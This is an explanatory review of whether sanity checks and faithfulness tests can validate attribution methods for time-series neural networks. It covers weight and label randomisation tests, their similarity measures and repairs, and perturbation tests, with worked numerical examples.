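# Can Sanity Checks and Faithfulness Tests Validate Explanations of Time-Series Models?

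## Explanations of time-series models and what it means to validate one

A time series is a list of numbers in order of time, such as the voltage of an electrocardiogram, the vibration of a bearing or the hourly load on a power grid. When a neural network turns such a series into a diagnosis or a forecast, the people who rely on it often want to know which moments mattered. Attribution methods give each time point a score that is supposed to show how much it mattered to the network's output. Two methods can score the same series very differently for the same network, and nobody has an independent record of what the network relied on. Researchers have therefore devised tests to decide which scores to believe, but it is an open question whether the tests are fit for that purpose.

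### Time series and the networks that process them

*Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) defines a univariate series as an ordered set of $T$ real values, $X = [x_1, \dots, x_T]$. A multivariate series consists of several such series, called channels, such as the twelve leads of an electrocardiogram. In classification, a network computes a probability for each of several classes and assigns the whole series to one of them, and an attribution explains the score of one class. In forecasting, the network predicts later values from earlier ones, and an attribution explains one predicted value. Much of the research concerns classification, where researchers can use the same datasets from the UCR archive, a large public collection of labelled series.

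A recurrent network processes the series one step at a time and carries forward a hidden state that summarizes the earlier steps. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest version as $h_t = \sigma(W^{In}x_t + W^{Rec}h_{t-1} + b)$. The network multiplies the new measurement and the old state by learned weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a nonlinear function $\sigma$. An early measurement can affect the final output only through every state in between, so its gradient (the rate at which the output changes as that measurement changes) is a product with one factor per step. If each factor is 0.9, the product over a hundred steps is about 0.00003. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, counters this vanishing gradient by adding a cell state, $c_t = G^i c'_t + G^f c_{t-1}$. The term $c'_t$ is candidate new content, and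 the input gate $G^i$ and forget gate $G^f$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. A forget gate near 1 keeps old content almost intact. A third gate controls how much of the cell state enters the hidden state. Recurrent networks were rare in classification at the time of the 2018 review, partly because they are hard to train on long series.

A one-dimensional convolutional network slides short filters along the series. For example, a filter with the values ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ computes a moving average, but in a real network, training sets the values. The network applies the same filter at every position, so the filter responds to a pattern wherever it occurs. Pooling then summarizes the filter outputs. Local pooling keeps the average or maximum of each small window, while global pooling reduces the whole time axis to one number per filter.

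Four convolutional designs recur. *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) introduced two of them to time series. The fully convolutional network (FCN) has three layers with filters of length 8, 5 and 3, followed by global average pooling. The residual network (ResNet) stacks three blocks of such layers and adds each block's input to its output, a shortcut that lets gradients flow through a deep network. The temporal convolutional network (TCN) uses causal filters, so its output at any time depends only on measurements up to that time. It also spaces the filter values apart so that a short filter spans a long stretch of the series. The fourth design, proposed in *InceptionTime* (Ismail Fawaz, Lucas and colleagues, 2019) and known by the same name, averages the outputs of five networks that differ only in their random starting weights.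 Each network applies filters of length 10, 20 and 40 in parallel.

These designs differ in how long a pattern they can detect. If each layer $i$ has filters of length $k_i$ that move one point at a time, a unit in the last layer depends on $1 + \sum_i (k_i - 1)$ input points, called its receptive field. The receptive field is 14 points for the FCN, 40 for the ResNet and 235 along the longest filters of InceptionTime's six stacked modules. Global pooling then combines all positions, so the FCN's output depends on the whole series, but only through segments 14 points long.

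### What attribution methods compute

The most basic score is the gradient of the output with respect to each input value. Input times gradient multiplies that slope by the value itself, which turns a sensitivity into something closer to a contribution. Both can go wrong where the output has levelled off: a network that is already certain hardly responds to a small nudge anywhere, even at the heartbeat that made it certain. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline series $\bar{x}$, often all zeros, to the actual series:

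$$a_t = (x_t - \bar{x}_t)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_t}\,d\alpha$$

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the series many times over and averages the resulting gradients, to suppress their erratic local variation.

Three more methods also work backwards through the network but compute something other than the plain gradient. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals at each rectified linear unit (a unit that outputs zero for any negative input). Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, weights each filter's activation by its average gradient and adds the results to give a coarse map over time.

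The remaining methods treat the network as a black box. Occlusion overwrites a short window of the series and measures how much the output changes. One version that Zhao and colleagues describe sets a tenth of the series to zero at a time. LIME generates many altered copies of the series and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the network's outputs on them. The coefficients of this model are the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It scores a time point by the average change in output when that point is added to those already known, over every order in which the points could be added.

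With so many methods, disagreement is to be expected. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that a method must derive a score for every input value from a single prediction, a problem with infinitely many solutions. Designers narrow the choice with axioms such as completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and that for the baseline. An attribution that divides this total equally among all time points satisfies completeness but is useless, which supports the review's caution that the axioms may not be sufficient.

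### Faithful and plausible explanations

In a photograph of a dog, a viewer can at least see whether the highlighted pixels fall on the dog, but an accelerometer signal has no recognizable object to check against. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) observe in *Don't Get Me Wrong* that time series come from very diverse sensors and processes and often lack the patches and textures that help people locate things in images. They argue that even a domain expert cannot easily judge whether an explanation matches the network's reasoning or the features that separate the classes.

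Early work relied on visual inspection. Wang, Yan and Oates inspected class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, on a dataset with three simple shapes. The map for one class highlighted a sharp drop, another a sharp rise followed by a gentle decline, and the third a long plateau. This is reassuring, but it shows only that the maps matched the shapes a person would have picked out.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. For an attribution, faithfulness is the degree to which the scores reflect what the model relied on. They argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation of it. Expert annotations have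 the same problem. A cardiologist marks where a model ought to find its evidence, so a faithful explanation of a bad model should not match those marks.

Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not help validate the explanations either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with an explanation system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the classifier works.

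*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advised researchers not to claim that explanations of deep networks are faithful while the ground truth for faithfulness remained an open question. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

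### What the model used and what the data contain

Plausibility and predictive value are both easy to confuse with faithfulness. Suppose that in every series in a dataset, the values at time points 40 and 90 are equal, and that this shared value determines the label. Both points then predict the label equally well, so a network needs only one of them. If it uses only point 40, so that its output is $f(x) = x_{40}$, changing point 90 has no effect on the output.

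*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) works out the difference for Shapley values. Scoring a feature requires the model's expected output when only some features are known, and the unknown features can be handled in two ways. The interventional version breaks the link between known and unknown features. For a linear model, it gives each feature its weight times its distance from the mean; with a mean of 0 and a value of 1 at both time points, point 40 scores 1 and point 90 scores 0. The observational version infers the unknown features from the known ones. Since either point's value can be inferred exactly from the other's, whichever point is added first gets the full score of 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each 0.5. If the points are only partly correlated, with correlation $\rho$ (and normally distributed with equal variance), point 90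 still scores $\rho/2$.

The effect appears in real data too. Chen and colleagues used a health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model. The interventional values gave it no importance, but the observational values gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses.

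Both the observational and interventional versions have their uses. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the observational ranking recovered more of the true genes than the interventional one. For a model of loan defaults, resetting an applicant's features to their averages lowered the predicted risk much faster in the interventional order than in the observational one. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two versions give the same result only when features are mutually independent, and neighbouring points in a time series seldom are.

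Faithfulness concerns the model, so in the two-point example the faithful scores are 1 and 0, even if a specialist who knows that both points carry the information would find 0.5 and 0.5 more sensible. However, showing that the model does not use point 90 requires changing that point while leaving point 40 alone, which produces a kind of series that never occurs in the training data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives an example with two correlated features in which interventional averaging forces the model to extrapolate into regions with little or no training data. Observational averaging is an alternative, but it requires a further model of how the features relate to one another, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes.

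### The validation argument

To validate an attribution is to give good grounds for believing that it is faithful. Researchers look for those grounds in a small family of tests. A randomisation test replaces a network's trained weights or its training labels with random ones and measures whether the attribution changes. A perturbation test overwrites time points in the order of their scores and measures how the output responds, and a retraining test first trains a new network on the overwritten data. Taken together, good results support the attribution on five premises:

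1. The explanation depends on the model.
2. Perturbing a time point removes its information and adds nothing else.
3. The model's output on the perturbed series is meaningful.
4. The verdict does not hinge on arbitrary settings, such as how many points to perturb or what to write in their place.
5. The test's score agrees with the truth in cases where the truth is known.

The first premise is a bare minimum, since a map that stays the same whatever the network has learned can hardly describe what it learned. The second is harder to satisfy than it seems, because writing a zero into a smooth temperature curve removes a reading but also adds an abrupt change. In their review of gradient methods, Wang and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell whether a prediction falls because important features were removed or because noise was added. The third premise can fail even when the deletion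 adds no such artifact, as it may in the two-point example, because the network was not trained on series like the one that results.

If the fourth premise fails, two laboratories can rank the same methods in opposite orders with no fact to settle which is right. The fifth premise allows tests to be calibrated. Researchers can plant a pattern at a known place in synthetic data and see whether a test favours the attributions that find it. But planting a pattern determines what predicts the label, and a network may still rely on something else, so researchers also need to check that the model uses the pattern.

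A test can give a good score to an unfaithful explanation (a false pass) or a bad score to a faithful one (a false fail). For example, a method that ignores the network and marks the tallest peaks may pass, because setting peaks to zero distorts a series far more than setting its quiet stretches to zero, and that distortion alone may make the output collapse. A false fail can occur when a network outputs the larger of two equal spikes and an attribution correctly marks both. Overwriting either spike by itself doesn't change the output, so a test that perturbs one point at a time would count this against the attribution. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such tests to an assumption, which they do not necessarily endorse, that different parts of the input contribute independently. The two-spike network violates this assumption.

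They identify another common assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that view, a method that explains two models differently when their predictions match is unfaithful. The dataset with the repeated value is a counterexample, at least if agreeing on naturally occurring series is enough to count as making the same predictions. One network could use point 40 and another point 90, and their predictions would agree on every series in the data. A faithful method ought to explain these networks differently, so it would be wrongly judged unfaithful.

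Some tests check a condition that is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, so passing them may prove little. A randomisation test, for example, checks whether an explanation depends on the model's weights. If a trained network's gradient map is reversed in time, the reversed map changes with the weights just as the original does. It should therefore pass the test whenever the original passes, even though it highlights the wrong moments.

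Passing a test is stronger evidence that an explanation is faithful when fewer unfaithful explanations also pass. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate explanations are faithful and that every faithful one passes. If 80 per cent of the unfaithful ones also pass, a pass raises the probability of faithfulness from 50 to about 56 per cent. If only 5 per cent of them pass, it rises to about 95 per cent. In both cases, a failure would prove an explanation unfaithful, but only because every faithful one is assumed to pass.

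Such calculations treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Jacovi and Goldberg object to this because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will be wrong on some input. They call for assessing degrees of faithfulness, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input. Any rate of false passes or false fails therefore depends on deciding how much faithfulness is enough and what is being tested. Löffler and colleagues average their scores over all the series in a dataset, and a method with an excellent average can still give a wrong explanation for one patient's heartbeat.

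## Randomisation tests of whether an explanation depends on the trained model

Researchers can directly test the first premise of the validation argument, that an explanation depends on the model, by erasing what the network has learned and checking whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) developed two such tests for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and other researchers have applied them to time series. The results can depend on which layers the researcher randomises, how they compare the maps and what task the network learned.

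### How the two tests work

In a weight randomisation test, the researcher computes an attribution map for one input and a chosen class using a trained network. The researcher then replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, recomputes the map for the same input and class, and measures how similar the two maps are. In cascading randomisation, the researcher goes on to randomise the layer below as well, and continues downwards until no trained weights remain. In a second version, the researcher randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, which shows which layers the attribution depends on. If the maps stay similar, the method is insensitive to what the randomised weights encoded before they were replaced.

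Label randomisation requires training a second network. Adebayo and colleagues trained one of the same design on shuffled labels until its accuracy on the training set exceeded 95 per cent. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new data. They then compared the two networks' attributions on the same test inputs. They argue that if an explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) calls this test extremely time-consuming, because a network takes a long time to fit random labels and needs its own training settings. Most of the later debate has concerned weight randomisation.

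Both tests need a measure of similarity. Spearman correlation ranks the time points by score in each map and correlates the ranks, so it is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and -1 for opposite ones. Researchers compute it with or without the signs of the scores. Without them, a point that counts strongly against a class ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch, or window by window in a time series:

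$$\text{SSIM}(A, B) = \frac{c_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\times\frac{c_2 + 2\,s_{AB}}{c_2 + s_A^2 + s_B^2}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of a patch, $s^2$ is its variance, $s_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. Identical maps score 1.

### Which methods failed on images

Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and on smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. They randomised Inception v3's weights in 17 stages. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps looked nearly the same however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. On X-rays of children's hands, the Guided Backpropagation maps of a trained network and a wholly random one were virtually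 indistinguishable. The group compared such methods to edge detectors, which outline the objects in an image without using any model.

The design of a convolutional network can produce this effect without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single filter, a rectified linear unit at each position and a sum over all positions. In one dimension, with filter weights $w_{-1}, w_0, w_1$, the gradient at time $t$ is

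$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} a_{t-k}\,w_k,$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. On a flat stretch the three values of $a$ agree, so the gradient is constant. Around a spike they can differ, and the map changes there. A network with random weights may therefore still mark the heartbeats in an electrocardiogram.

The results for Integrated Gradients and input times gradient depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception had been randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Grad-CAM's result also depended on the measure. The group counted it among the methods that passed, yet its SSIM curve for Inception was among the highest, along with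 those of the two methods that failed.

### A false fail in four numbers

A linear model with four time points shows how absolute values can mislead. The model's output is the sum of each input value times its weight, so the gradient is the list of weights.

| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input value | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Random weight | 0.5 | -0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
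| Input times gradient, trained | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Input times gradient, random | 2.5 | -0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In absolute value, the two input-times-gradient maps rank the points identically, so their Spearman correlation is 1. The absolute gradients have a correlation of only 0.4. A researcher relying on these correlations would pass the gradient and fail input times gradient. Other random weights would hardly change the second result, because points 3 and 4 score zero whatever the weights are. As long as the first two weights are not zero, the correlation for input times gradient cannot fall below 0.78.

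Yet input times gradient gives the exact contributions for both models. The trained model's output is 7, and setting point 1 or point 2 to zero lowers it by exactly 5 or 2, respectively. The random model's output is 1.7, which is 2.5 minus 0.8. The maps look alike because both outputs come entirely from the only two nonzero points. The test is therefore wrong to fail the method, at least if the attribution is supposed to show contributions to this particular output. Someone who wanted to know what the model had learned in general would still prefer the gradient, because it shows that points 3 and 4 have the largest weights. Discarding the signs causes much of the failure, since keeping them lowers the correlation between the input-times-gradient maps to 0.33.

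Sundararajan and Taly (2018) found the same effect in real data in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, which discusses an earlier 2018 workshop paper by Adebayo's group. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each of these pixels a score of zero for any network. Shared zeros inflate the rank correlation between two maps of absolute scores. If the remaining scores are unrelated, the correlation is about 0.86 when half the scores are zero in both maps and about 0.98 when 80 per cent are. Zeros used to pad a time series to a fixed length also get scores of zero when the baseline is zero.

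When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply but levelled off at around 0.4. The remaining correlation came from the input, which multiplies the gradient in both maps. Multiplying the same images by unrelated random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424. When they restored the signs, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the experiment had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy.

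The input factor causes more trouble in some kinds of data than in others. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed Integrated Gradients with and without it. On Inception, removing the factor roughly halved the SSIM between original and randomised maps. On BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews, the similarity was close to zero either way. A word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added the scores over that list, so positive and negative scores tended to cancel. Part of the contrast may come from the measures, because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used Spearman correlation for images, the similarity also fell to nearly zero after the first randomisation. Networks for time series usually take the measurements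 directly as input, as image networks take pixels, so the advice to compare maps with and without the factor applies to them too.

One response is to change the attribution method so that it passes. For a network of rectified linear units without added constants, multiplying the input by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda$. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, differentiate this relation at $\lambda = 1$ to show that the input-times-gradient scores add up exactly to the output, as they do in the linear example. They then compute a map for every class. In the chosen class's map, they keep a positive score only where it is the highest of any class and a negative score only where it is the lowest, and set all other scores to zero. In a random network no class has an advantage, so with the thousand classes of ImageNet, the photograph collection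 on which Inception was trained, the map becomes almost blank and the method passes. In a two-class task, such as telling normal from abnormal heartbeats, at least half of a random map would remain. After the deletions, the scores also no longer add up exactly to the output.

### When the right explanation survives randomisation

Suppose every series in a dataset is a flat line with one spike, and the spike's shape determines the class. A faithful map of the trained network marks the spike, but a random network's map may mark it too, since the series contains nothing else to respond to. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, make this objection to the image experiments, where a single centred object usually determines the label. In their causal analysis, they treat the task as a confounder because it shapes both the trained model and the images on which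 researchers compare the maps. Similar maps may therefore result from the task and not from the method.

They tested this with tasks in which a trained network should rely on a particular part of the image that a random network would not favour. In one, the network detected whether the bottom half of a handwritten digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network was trained to identify the digit and another to identify the shape, each reaching 99 per cent accuracy. The third task used pairs of small photographs placed side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one determining the label. On all three tasks, the Guided Backpropagation maps of the trained and random networks looked clearly different. In the tasks with two objects, the trained network's maps also highlighted the object relevant to the task.

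The evidence is example maps compared by eye, but it refutes the general claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. It does not show that the method is sensitive to the model on a given dataset. A hospital that finds identical maps for its trained network and a random one still has no reason to think that the map shows what training added. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test itself may be too weak to choose between the gradient and Guided Backpropagation, because both pass once the tasks are well designed.

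Even on a suitable task, cascading randomisation from the output layer leaves much of the model unchanged. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, write a partly randomised network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ is the random upper layers. If $\phi$ does not respond to a time point, neither does $f$, whatever $g$ is. A faithful attribution must give that point a low score before and after randomisation, which keeps the two attribution maps similar.

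Points that strongly activate $\phi$ also tend to stay important, because random weights change the output but rarely change which region contributes most to it. Suppose a unit with random weights receives input from two equally sized groups of units, and every unit in the first group is at least ten times as active as any in the second. Binder and colleagues proved that the chance of the weaker group's contribution matching or exceeding a positive contribution from the stronger group is at most about 3 per cent.

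The shortcuts in a ResNet preserve still more, because a signal can bypass a random layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised layers in a 34-layer ResNet, its outputs for the 1,000 classes remained significantly correlated with the original ones. A faithful explanation of such a network should also change only partly, so it may count against a method if its maps change completely.

Noise can also make a low similarity score misleading. If the scores in two maps are unrelated, the covariance in the SSIM formula is zero and the second factor shrinks to $c_2/(c_2 + s_A^2 + s_B^2)$, which is close to zero when the maps vary a lot. An "attribution" that ignores the network and draws fresh random numbers each time would therefore do almost perfectly on the randomisation test. Gradients of deep networks with rectified linear units resemble noise, so the measure favours them over smoother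 maps. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation scored worse than the gradient methods under randomisation, but better when they blurred the highest-scoring patches of the image and measured the drop in output. They grant that blurring also creates implausible inputs, so the conflicting results do not by themselves show which test is right. They conclude that researchers should use randomisation only to detect whether an explanation changes at all, not to rank methods by how much it changes.

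### Two repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. Smooth MPRT (smooth model parameter randomisation test) reduces noise by adding small random disturbances to the input and averaging the attributions over about 50 such copies before comparing the trained and randomised networks. It also randomises from the input layer upwards, so that the lower layers do not stay trained until the end. With averaging, gradient-based methods scored worse, as Binder's argument predicts. The largest SSIM gap between any two methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one image network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

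Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of maps altogether. It randomises all weights at once and measures whether the attribution becomes more complex:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $e$ is the trained network's map and $\hat e$ is the random network's. To compute $\xi$, the researcher sorts a map's scores into $B$ bins, and $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. The entropy is low when most scores are nearly equal and high when they are spread evenly. A positive $q$ is supposed to indicate faithfulness, because a random network should yield a less informative map. The value of $q$ doesn't depend on the order of the layers or on a similarity measure.

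In the new version's rankings, Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad. Random attributions scored lower than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings they ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests, scoring each from 0 to 1 on how far its results stayed the same under slight disturbances of the input or the model and changed under severe ones. In each of the sixteen combinations of dataset, network and methods, one of the two repaired versions had the highest average score. However, each repaired version scored below the original in four combinations, and no average exceeded 0.74. The scores measure how consistent a test is, not whether its results match a known right answer.

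Efficient MPRT assumes that a faithful explanation becomes more complex when the model is randomised, but this isn't always true. In the four-point example, with four equal bins across the range of each map, the trained model's gradient has one score in each bin, while the random model's gradient has two in one bin and none in another. This makes the random gradient's entropy a quarter lower, so $q = -0.25$ even for the exact gradient of a linear model. Input times gradient gets about $-0.46$. Four points are far too few for a fair test, but they show that a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee a positive score.

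### Randomising networks for time series

Löffler and colleagues brought the cascading test to time series. They randomise from output to input, compute the SSIM between original and new maps at each of the $L$ stages, average over stages and over the $N$ series, and reverse the sign so that higher is better:

$$S = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{X}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\text{SSIM}(M(X), M_i(X))}{L}$$

The average combines the early stages of randomisation, where a faithful map should still resemble the original, with the final stage, where nothing the model learned remains. So a method whose maps change only at the end can get the same score as one whose maps change moderately throughout. Löffler and colleagues cite Yona and Greenfeld and accept that researchers should not rely on this score alone to compare methods.

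Cascading randomisation also assumes that a network's layers are ordered from top to bottom, which is only partly true of a recurrent network. A network with one recurrent layer applies the same input weights $W^{In}$ and recurrent weights $W^{Rec}$ at every time step. Unrolled over a hundred steps, it resembles a network of a hundred layers, but a researcher cannot randomise the last ten and keep the other ninety because they all share the same weights. The cascade therefore has two stages, the output weights and then the recurrent layer. Randomising the two recurrent-layer matrices separately gives more detail, since new input weights change how a measurement enters the memory and new recurrent weights change how long it stays there. In an LSTM, randomising only the forget gate would serve a similar purpose.

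Rank correlation can miss a large change in how quickly a model forgets its inputs. In the linear recurrence $h_t = r h_{t-1} + x_t$, with $h_T$ as the output, the gradient with respect to $x_t$ is $r^{T-t}$. If training gave $r = 0.9$ and randomisation gives $r = 0.5$, the gradient ten steps before the end falls from about 0.35 to 0.001. Both gradient maps still increase towards the last step, so their Spearman correlation is exactly 1 and the exact gradient fails the randomisation test. A measure that uses the size of the scores, such as the share of the total in the last ten steps, would detect the change.

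There is no standard method of randomisation either. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists versions that randomise all weights, single layers, or successive layers in either direction, and allows any suitable similarity measure. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) added noise to the weights of a network that predicts the decade of a climate map, and averaged the Spearman correlation over layers. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling keeps the average size of the weights, while adding noise keeps part of what they encode, so the same similarity score may mean different things in these studies.

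The Random Logit test randomises the class to be explained instead of the weights. It compares the explanation of the predicted class with that of another class. The test is uninformative for two-class problems if researchers explain class probabilities and ignore signs. The two probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients are opposites and have the same absolute values for every network.

### What a pass and a fail license

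No agreed similarity value separates a pass from a fail. Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their measures by comparing explanations with random maps, and obtained similarities very close to zero. For a method that multiplies by the input, the reference point should be higher, since Sundararajan and Taly found a similarity of 0.424 for maps that shared only the input. A better reference is the similarity between the maps of different random networks. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining models of the Earth system, randomised all the weights of a forecasting model with five different seeds, then compared the Integrated Gradients maps of the random models with those of the trained model and with one another. The trained model's maps were always less similar to the random models' maps than the random models' maps were to one another. This comparison accounts for what the input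 and the network's design contribute to every map, and it needs no fixed cut-off.

Passing such a comparison shows that training affects the explanation. This rules out methods that mark peaks or steep slopes whatever the network has learned, but it doesn't test whether the scores fall on the right moments. Reversing the maps in time leaves their Spearman correlation unchanged. It also leaves the Efficient MPRT score unchanged, because that score uses a histogram, which ignores where the scores are. The binary test also rules out few methods. Hedström and colleagues report that the explanations from every method they tested changed to some degree, so every method passed.

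A failed test can be more informative than a pass, but only after the researcher has ruled out causes other than a faulty method. If the signed maps remain similar after all the weights are randomised, across several seeds and on a task where the correct explanation should differ from a random network's, there is good reason to reject the method for that network and task. If the maps remain similar only in absolute value, or only while the lower layers are intact, the explanation may still be faithful.

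## Perturbation tests and the step from a changed prediction to faithfulness

Randomisation tests do not establish whether an attribution highlights the right time points. To test this, researchers perturb the input by overwriting the highest-ranked time points and run the trained network again. If the output falls steeply, they usually take that as evidence that the network relied on those points.

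### The procedure

A test on one series has five steps:

1. Compute an attribution for the class that the network predicts.
2. Rank the time points by score, or rank short segments by their average score.
3. Overwrite the top-ranked point or segment with a replacement value, then the next, leaving the earlier ones overwritten.
4. Feed each altered series to the network and record its output for the original class.
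5. Reduce the resulting curve to one number and average it over the dataset.

Some researchers replace every point above a cut-off at once, which gives a single measurement instead of a curve. In either version, the result can depend on how many points are replaced and what value replaces them. The test also uses only the order of the points in the attribution. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 produce the same curve as scores of 3, 2 and 1, so a good result cannot support a claim that one heartbeat mattered fifty times as much as another.

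### From photographs to sensor readings

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out this procedure for photographs, extending an earlier test that flipped binary pixels. They overwrote the 100 highest-ranked squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, one square after another, and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. They summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve:

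$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets denote an average over the images. The area is larger when the output falls earlier.

Samek and colleagues compared layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient magnitude and deconvolution (a relative of Guided Backpropagation) with a random order, using 5,040 images from each of three collections. Relevance propagation had the largest area on all three. The gradient did worse than the random order on one collection but at least started out better on another, which the same network classified. Samek and colleagues pointed out that this network had been trained only on the collection where the gradient started out better, so on the other the gradient described the network's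 behaviour in a region where training had not shaped that behaviour properly.

They also argued that the gradient shows which changes would make a photograph more or less like a car for the classifier, whereas the test measures which parts account for the present classification. The trained four-point linear model from the randomisation tests, with inputs 5, 1, 0 and 0 and weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, illustrates the difference. If the researcher overwrites two points with zeros in the order given by input times gradient, the output falls from 7 to 2 and then to 0. In the order given by the gradient, the researcher overwrites points 4 and 3, which are already zero, so the output stays at 7. The exact gradient therefore fails this test and input times gradient passes, whereas the rank correlation of absolute scores gave the opposite result.

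Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, applied the procedure to sensor data. They used nine datasets from the UCR archive and one of heartbeats, and trained a small convolutional network and an LSTM on each. If the paper describing a dataset supplied its own ResNet-based network, they tested that too. They altered every time point whose score exceeded a cut-off, such as the 90th percentile, and measured the loss of accuracy on the whole test set. Two of the alterations changed single points, setting them to zero or to the "inverse", which is the maximum of the series minus the value. The other two changed a short stretch starting at each marked point, either reversing it or setting it to its mean, so that the test would respond to slopes and patterns as well as isolated values.

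As a control, they altered the same number of randomly chosen points. If an explanation is correct, altering the points it marks as relevant should reduce accuracy more than altering random ones. The table gives the average normalised loss of accuracy for the two single-point alterations. DeepLIFT, one of the five methods, propagates differences from a reference input back through the network.

| Ranking | CNN, zero | CNN, inverse | LSTM, zero | LSTM, inverse | ResNet, zero | ResNet, inverse |
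|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

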